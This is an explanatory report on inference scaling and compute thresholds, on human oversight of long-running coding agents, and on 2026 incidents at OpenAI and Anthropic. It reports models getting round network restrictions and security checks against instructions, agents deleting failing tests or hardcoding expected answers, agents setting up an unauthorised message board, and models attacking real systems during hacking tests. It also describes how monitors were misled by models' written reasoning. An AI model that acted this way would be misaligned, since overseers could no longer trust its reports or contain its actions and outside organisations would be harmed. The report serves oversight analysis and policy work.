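Among developers, Google at least weighs the cost of the extra computing in its reports on Deep Think. Goemans and colleagues say that companies increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model can do. This is close to Brown's question, although Goemans and colleagues don't say which companies ask it or what sums those companies assume.

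Published figures are scarcer. Most of the benchmark sources that AISI's researchers checked gave no token budget, though outside testers such as AISI and Irregular have been more open.

The missing figures make some safety claims hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, Google reported impressive gains in AI research in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the company's threshold of concern. That is less reassuring if someone has the budget to try ten times and can tell which attempt worked, because they don't need a consistent model.

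### Laws that count training compute

Some laws sort models by a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train them. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it is in use. California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a test of the company's revenue.

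Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under EU rules to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that developers should count the computing that improves a model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety tests don't count, and neither does the computing that customers use after release.

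This partly covers the distillation that worried Ord. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about 2. If the old and new models are the same size and the developer keeps one sample in ten, generating the data uses over three times as much computing as training on it, so including it raises the count a lot. However, the guidelines leave out the computing used to train the older model. A developer that already has a very large model can use it to teach a smaller one, which may stay under the threshold.

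The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the category if its capabilities are equivalent, and it can change the threshold itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

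Bertuzzi was concerned that tens of models would soon pass a threshold chosen in 2023. Inference scaling is a reason to be cautious about raising the threshold in response, because any model that no longer met it could still be made much more capable if someone paid for longer runs.

### Ord's example

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives an example of how that could happen. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and give it 10,000 times as much inference. That is four factors of ten, so Ord's rule of thumb gives:

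24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The research Ord cites supports any value from 0.5 to 1 in place of the 0.7, so the result could fall anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

Running the rule backwards shows what it would cost to reach each level. The last column assumes a task that normally costs 10 cents.

| Level to match | Inference needed | Cost of the task |
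|---|---:|---:|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 27× | $2.70 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 720× | $72 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 19,000× | $1,900 |

Nobody would pay this for every question, but an attacker with a few important tasks might.

The example works only if the model can use that much inference, and Ord admits that many techniques plateau long before then. As evidence that the limits are moving, he notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. But those are two different models. Between o3's own compute settings, the score rose from 76% to 88%, which is a real gain but doesn't show that a single model can make good use of 10,000 times as much compute.

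By October 2025, Ord no longer thought the problem would "break" compute thresholds, only complicate them. Models with the most training compute can use extra inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable. He suggested that regulators could rely more on tests of what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU's law would allow this, but California's wouldn't.

### Does training compute still set the limit?

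MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has a particular stake in this question because its governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord's example describes the most powerful model the agreement would allow. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined the danger in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* as a fellow on that team's programme, though the conclusions are the author's and not necessarily MIRI's.

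Ruiloba Portilla grouped public benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens each model used. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and in every period scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times more inference compute to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the best performance still needs both training and inference compute, which somewhat weakens Ord's example.

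The exchange rate of 25 times is almost exactly what Ord's rule predicts, so it doesn't weaken his argument. The post's token counts are even more favourable to Ord. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the less-trained models needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 the others needed.

The disagreement is about plateaus, and the data on them have a serious weakness. The token counts seem to cover the whole test of 198 questions. If so, even the larger count is only about 8,000 tokens per question, far less than an agent uses in a day. The curves also compare different models, mostly at their normal settings, so they don't show what happens when one model is given more and more compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse, that most training figures for closed models are estimates, and that the analysis leaves out repeated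 attempts.

A more informative comparison is between two open-weight OpenAI models, the larger trained with about nine times the compute of the smaller. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. If that pattern holds beyond this one pair of models, extra inference will help small models catch up mostly on tasks that are not especially dangerous, and thresholds will keep some of their value.

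Ruiloba Portilla finds the training route harder to dismiss. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of ability has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes it much cheaper to produce long reasoning for new models to learn from. The estimate is very uncertain. Averaging the same data another way gives a factor of 32,000 a year, and leaving out one unusual group of results lowers that figure to 27.

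### Other remedies

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 ICML poster by Caparelli Piochi, puts more weight on an existing case, DeepSeek-R1. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. By Ord's rule, a model trained with that much compute needs only about 4.5 times the inference compute to perform like one at the threshold. But much of R1's skill came from being trained to reason, so it is also evidence that developers are getting more out of each unit of training compute.

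Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's Code of Practice. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum, and, in high-risk uses, keep full records of the model's reasoning that auditors could request. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, but the records are useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

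The weak point is that the limit is declared "for one call". In the earlier example, the agent wrote only 1,000 tokens per call but made about 2,850 calls in 24 hours, so a per-call limit would give almost no indication of how much work it did. A limit per task would be more useful but harder to define, since a user can split one task across several accounts or agents.

*The Inference Gap* also overstates the scale of agents' work when it says that their combined inference can far exceed the computing used in training. That can be true of all customers together, but a single task uses far less. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have to generate about 30 trillion to match the computing used in its training, and the 11-day Fermat run generated 6 billion.

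Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for any improvement that doesn't come from the base model or its standard training. These gains include extra inference, better scaffolds and tools, and access to restricted assets. For example, a technique for combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba match OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" setting. Once somebody publishes such a technique, anyone can copy it, and tests run before it was invented could not have included it.

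They want developers to keep testing models after release and to watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques. They would also move some responsibility to other organisations. A company whose product makes a model much more dangerous would have to test that product, and cloud providers might check customers' identities or look for unusual spikes in computing. Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if companies that build on its models took on more of the responsibility. But Google is also a large cloud provider, so the proposals don't all favour it.

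Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. They partly accept this, but reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best possible performance stays the same. The second is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable. They acknowledge obstacles, including privacy law, cost and the large number of companies involved, and they doubt that misuse will always take enough computing to stand out. AISI's figures support that doubt, since a cloud provider is unlikely to notice a customer who spends $168.

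## How long Claude Code runs and when people step in

The tests described so far measure what a model can do when nobody steps in, but in ordinary use somebody usually can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often people do. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products.

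### What Anthropic measured

Claude Code works in turns. The user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. The turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Anthropic measured the elapsed time of each turn. A session usually contains several turns, so someone who works with the agent all afternoon may produce dozens of short ones.

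Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Turns get shorter when a model is faster or an agent shares the work with other agents, even if the user supervises no more closely. More ambitious tasks make turns longer. The group of people in the data also changed, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February.

Clock time includes time spent waiting for other programs and doesn't measure the quality of the work. The turn data also cover only interactive sessions, which leaves out jobs that a script starts overnight. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), reports that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

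Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next in the API data, so it had Claude judge each action separately, including how risky it was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

### Most turns are short

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because of the new users or because people had gone back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

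A typical session has about four turns, so someone with five sessions a day would have a turn this long about once every 50 working days.

These figures are nearly a year old. The best later data come from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which is based on records of Claude Code sessions from companies that use Jellyfish's software.

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---:|---:|
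| Anthropic | Early October 2025 | about 45 seconds | under 25 minutes |
| Anthropic | Early January 2026 | about 45 seconds | over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

The Jellyfish data don't show that the longest turns doubled again by spring, because they cover different users, are rounded to whole minutes and include idle gaps within turns. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

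Some turns now last far longer than these figures. In November, rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* described a turn that ran for 23 hours after a single prompt. A team of 22 long-lived helper agents used about two thirds of the tokens.

### Why METR's five hours is a different measure

At the time of the February study, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile run time in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. These figures don't necessarily mean that users let the model work for only a seventh of the time it could manage.

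METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Anthropic's figure measures how long the model ran. METR also tests models without human interruption or real-world consequences, whereas a Claude Code turn ends whenever the model asks a question.

Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree shows how much this matters. At 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate works out at roughly 6 to 49 hours of human work for every hour the model ran. At the same rate, a 42-minute turn would contain 4 to 34 hours of human work, so METR's five hours might not exceed what people already get from the longest turns. (Opus 4.7 is newer than the model METR tested, and gotree was an unusually well-defined job.)

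Anthropic says the two measures aren't directly comparable, but infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its better evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, when they should have jumped with each better model if ability were the only limit.

Jellyfish's data fit this less well. After Opus 4.7 came out, the 99.9th percentile in those data briefly rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90, about the same as with the previous model. The overhang is plausible, but nobody has measured its size. Anthropic earns more when customers let its models run longer.

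### What changes with experience

Until this summer, Claude Code asked for permission before most actions unless the user turned on auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

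That is probably part of it, but Anthropic doesn't report interruptions per minute, and turns without approval requests may well last longer. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, they would interrupt about as often per minute as beginners. The heavy users are also an unusual group. Anthropic included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day.

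Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic can't say whether the agent stops at the right moments, and some of the questions may be unnecessary.

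Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that intervening less did not worsen results. But Claude classified which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the product better than most customers do.

People can oversee an agent by approving each action, watching and interrupting it, approving its work at checkpoints, or reviewing the result. A long run makes each of these harder in a different way.

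### Approving each action

If a run makes 200 approval requests and the user takes five minutes on average to answer, the requests add 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, to the run. A user who usually answers quickly can cause almost the same delay, for example by answering 180 requests in 10 seconds each and the other 20 in 48 minutes each because of meetings and lunch.

The next table applies the same five-minute wait to the 24-hour agent from the first section, which took about 2,850 steps. The third row uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions through its API can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer.

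| What needs approval | Requests | Added waiting time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every step | 2,850 | 10 days |
| One step in 14 | about 200 | 17 hours |
| Only actions that can't be undone | about 23 | 2 hours |
| The plan and the finished work | 2 | 10 minutes |

When permission requests add 17 hours of waiting to a day's work, users have a strong reason to turn them off, and many do. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with requests bypassed.

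People who leave approval requests on rarely refuse one. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%. A high approval rate alone is little evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and people should approve them.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the research company running the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

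If those rates applied to the run with 200 requests, and one dangerous command appeared at a random point, the user would spend 17 hours waiting and have about an 8% chance of catching the command.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since more than 80% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval, which is a reason for an outside team to repeat it.

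Studies of developers at work point in the same direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who didn't, so warnings alone may not help much. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

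Since 14 August, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Willison (2026) agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses 11% and wants more independent confirmation. A later section covers how well automated monitors work on long runs.

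By December, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users who want to approve every action now have to choose to do so, whereas the February study described people who had chosen to stop.

### Watching and interrupting

An experienced user who doesn't approve each action can still watch the agent and stop it. This works for a ten-minute turn but is hard to keep up for a ten-hour one. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Wu and colleagues cite later research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, and people use agents largely so that they can do other things.

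Agents also write more than people have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Some people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

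Jellyfish counts a turn as having low supervision if the person is active for at most 30% of it. That was true of 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest ones. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since five minutes of attention is half of a ten-minute turn but only 5% of a 100-minute one. The figures still show that very few people sit with an agent throughout a long turn.

People who interrupt Claude seldom give danger as the reason. In the February study, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Interruptions are therefore good evidence that somebody was paying attention, but weak evidence that they would have noticed a harmful action. People also need good controls to interrupt, and the next section covers those that OpenAI gave its users.

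### Approving at checkpoints

A checkpoint is a planned stop for an important decision, such as whether to accept a plan or publish the finished work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits its code. Other agents work alone until they reach a specified risk. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as common triggers.

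People seem to take decisions about plans more seriously than permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably requests for changes, not signs that a plan was dangerous, but they show that people don't approve plans automatically.

But reading a plan carefully doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced data analysts work with an AI agent on a policy question. At four points in the analysis, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options, and the agent argued honestly for it. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

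Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't making mistakes. But over a long run with many such choices, the agent could end up deciding most of them even if a person approved every one. Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches.

A checkpoint may never happen. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that software enforces some checkpoints, while others depend only on a written instruction to stop. Relying on a written instruction is riskier on a long run, because one such as "ask me before deleting anything" can get lost when the model summarises its record.

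A person's answer can also come too late. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. During these waits, the agent's process may restart, messages may go missing and the supplier may raise the price.

Prakash recommends durable execution, in which the software saves the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts, skips the completed steps and continues from the saved results. This stops the agent from losing the manager's answer, but the method can't check whether that answer still makes sense.

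Suppose the manager approves 1,000 parts at $10 each, but the supplier's price has risen to $13 by the time the agent orders. The saved approval is still in place, but the manager agreed to spend $10,000, not $13,000. A safer approval would include a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent would check both just before ordering. In software, an agent given permission on Monday to delete an unused database could do a lot of damage by deleting it on Wednesday if a colleague has since started using it.

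### Reviewing the result

Many people who use long runs rely mainly on checking the finished work. This takes the least time while the agent is running, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, and the review can take very long. In Jellyfish's data, long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need almost 30 hours to read that much.

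Developers therefore look for shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some of the developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) argues that this is how people fool themselves. Gorman, who trains software developers, suspects that many who claim to have run agents unattended for days haven't noticed that the work is broken. Agents are known to declare success after failing, and they sometimes delete a failing test or write code that simply returns the answer a test expects. Gorman calls this "silent failing". The agent then builds later work on the mistake.

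If an agent gets each of 100 dependent steps right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, only 37% of its runs will be free of errors. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this model is pessimistic, but a longer run still gives an early mistake more time to spread.

Gorman's preferred check is mutation testing, in which a developer puts small faults into the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests still pass, they are little evidence that the original code works. Gorman says this usually shows a high chance that unattended code is broken, but doesn't say how many projects the claim is based on.

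Gorman also overstates the case in claiming that nobody has corroborated evidence of reliable long unattended runs. Anthropic's Fermat proof passed a strict check, and the best versions of gotree very nearly did. The agent could not pass either check by changing it, but most everyday work has no check that strict.

Anthropic's follow-up study gives some idea of how often good evidence is missing. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have got what they wanted and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, only 28% to 33% of sessions met this standard. Most of the others at least partly succeeded, as far as Claude could judge from the transcript. But silent failures would look like successes to Claude, and some could meet the stricter standard too, since an agent can get passing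 tests by deleting a test that fails.

### Does a slow run give people more time?

Slow runs can be safer because people have longer to notice a problem and stop it. As an earlier section showed, a monitor is much more likely to catch a 43-hour attack than a 15-hour one. The same would apply to a person who checked occasionally.

However, a run can be long because the model is slow or has a lot to do, and a supervisor gets more time for each action only if the model is slow. The 24-hour agent takes a step about every 30 seconds. At that rate, a week-long job would give the supervisor about 20,000 steps to watch instead of 2,850.

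Extra time helps most with problems that build up gradually, such as an agent working on the wrong thing. Someone who checks every eight hours would discover this after about four hours on average, when the run would have wasted about $45 at the earlier price of $270 a day. Extra time helps very little with a command that deletes a database, because the deletion takes seconds however long the run is.

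A long run also makes it more likely that nobody is watching, since anyone who starts a 23-hour job will probably sleep through part of it. The extra time is useful if the agent raises an alarm or somebody has agreed to check at set times, but the Jellyfish figures suggest that people mostly leave long turns alone.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is.

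The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An ordinary coding agent wouldn't usually count as high-risk, but an agent that spent a week sorting job applications probably would. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Anthropic argues that no law should, because requiring approvals would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its testers' results support it.

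Anthropic would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, which is harder to check than a record of approvals. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize legal frameworks for assuming oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. A provider could install a stop button for a week-long run but have nobody on duty at night to press it. A regulator could instead ask how soon someone would see an overnight alert, and how much the agent could do before then.

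## Why OpenAI paused its long-running model

In mid-2026, OpenAI stopped its staff from using one of its most capable models because of what the model had done on long runs. The model had made news in May by disproving the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old guess about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

OpenAI paused access to the model because it did things that the company's existing tests hadn't caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (published 20 July 2026). OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI restored limited access after changing the model and its safeguards.

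### An hour to get past a restriction

One incident happened during a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But under the contest's rules, entrants are supposed to post in a public repository, and the model followed those rules instead.

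A restriction on outside access blocked the model. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restriction and then published the results. Earlier models had stopped at the restriction.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it and brought the number of steps down from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

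The leak did no obvious harm, and the contest benefited from it. But the model had broken an explicit instruction, and OpenAI couldn't take the results back. A tester who stopped the run after 30 minutes would have seen no breach, which is the problem Brown raised about testing models that work for months.

### Why persistence makes rare failures likely

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying, which gave it many more chances to do something unwanted.

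Suppose a model takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps on average, and each step is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unwanted action in a run of n steps is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Length of run | Chance of at least one unwanted action |
|---|---:|
| 100 steps | 1% |
| 1,000 steps | 10% |
| 2,850 steps (the earlier 24-hour agent) | 25% |
| 10,000 steps | 63% |
| 20,000 steps (a week at the same pace) | 86% |

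To get the risk of the week-long run back down to 1%, a developer would have to make unwanted actions 200 times rarer, or one in every 2 million steps.

Real steps aren't independent, though. If they were, a hundred runs of 100 steps would be as risky as one run of 10,000, and testers could find the problem using only short runs, since 300 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one unwanted action.

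Failures may instead cluster on certain tasks. Suppose one task in 100 leads the model to take an unwanted action once every 100 steps, and the other 99 never do. The average is still one unwanted action per 10,000 steps, but only 1% of 10,000-step runs would contain any, instead of 63%. Each of those runs would contain about 100.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is evidence of clustering. During hacking tests, the OpenAI agents behind the break-in had set up a message board without permission and shared their findings there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The test had 898 tasks, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before.

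The risk may also rise during a run. OpenAI found that some agents tried increasingly risky strategies as they used more reasoning, presumably because they had run out of legitimate things to try. It lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the incident. (The company doesn't say whether the paused model was involved.)

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Many safeguards for agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. Suppose a company lets an agent make purchases of up to $100 each without approval. The agent could make fifty $90 purchases, spending $4,500 without anyone approving the total.

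In OpenAI's second example, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model found a way around the check and told the user it had done so. OpenAI concludes that a model on a long run can learn what an approval system misses. OpenAI now also checks what outcome a series of actions is leading to, which is called trajectory-level monitoring.

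But showing a monitor more of a run may also expose it to more of the model's justifications for its actions. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

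Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. In another incident, the monitor raised an alert only because the model had written down the harm it caused.

### Instructions lose their force

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model kept to users' intentions for longer.

An instruction can get lost in a summary, but it can also become less effective while the model can still read it. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns in between, in 40%.

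Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. Three turns is a tiny part of a run with almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction given only at the start may have little effect by the end. Repeating important limits just before risky actions would probably help, and having software enforce them would probably be better.

Forgetting may not explain the NanoGPT incident, however. The instructions conflicted, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the model forgot the one about Slack or gave priority to the contest's rules.

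### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made four changes before restoring access. It built new tests from the incidents, because a test should resemble real use in content and length. It trained the model further to remember instructions and take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect a long run and see when the monitor had intervened.

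After a pause, the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. If most alarms are false, users could tire of them, as they do of permission requests. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it through them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, those that go against what the user or the company wants. OpenAI doesn't give the detection rate before or after the change, so the safeguards could still miss most of these actions or catch nearly all of them.

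The replays were also imperfect, because the model didn't always try the same thing again, due to chance and small differences in the set-up. OpenAI already knew about these failures, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

OpenAI judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be low-severity, but at least one could have been worse. When its machine froze, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

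By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### Does patching each failure hide the next?

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and being candid about it, but argued that the company hadn't fixed the underlying problem. The model still prioritized finishing its task over following its instructions, and the new safeguards mostly worked by catching it when it did. A company that keeps patching individual failures, he wrote, is sitting on a "time bomb", because more capable models will do things that nobody thought to look for.

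He also doubted that the model had broken out because it forgot it wasn't supposed to. He thought a model that looks for holes in its sandbox is a serious problem even if it finds none, so he took little comfort from the fact that earlier models hadn't got out. He suggested that it might be right to treat the training run as a failure and start again, since continuing risks teaching the model to hide its misbehaviour. But he admitted that this standard currently looks unreasonably high.

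OpenAI's case for gradual deployment is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. If a company first gives a few people access and watches closely, it can discover failures while they are still fairly harmless, and pause or withdraw the model. This is roughly what happened with the long-running model, and it worked better than giving everyone access at once would have.

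But gradual deployment can't protect against what a model does before anyone deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and OpenAI hadn't applied its reasoning monitors to those tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant those signs were.

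OpenAI did much more in response to that incident than it had after the earlier failures. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, which takes considerable computing power.

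OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. This is closer to what Mowshowitz wanted, because it targets the tendency to keep going regardless of the consequences. In August, the company gave no results for this training, so it is hard to say how much it helps.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

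In all four incidents, the model was attempting a hacking exercise and had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a set-up error had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
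| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

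These incidents are separate from the one at AISI, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and that the models seemed to have believed everything was simulated. In September, it said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, and it criticised the models for recklessness and biased reasoning.

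The evidence against Mythos 5 was especially strong. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

### Did the length of the runs matter?

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the length seems to have contributed to all four incidents.

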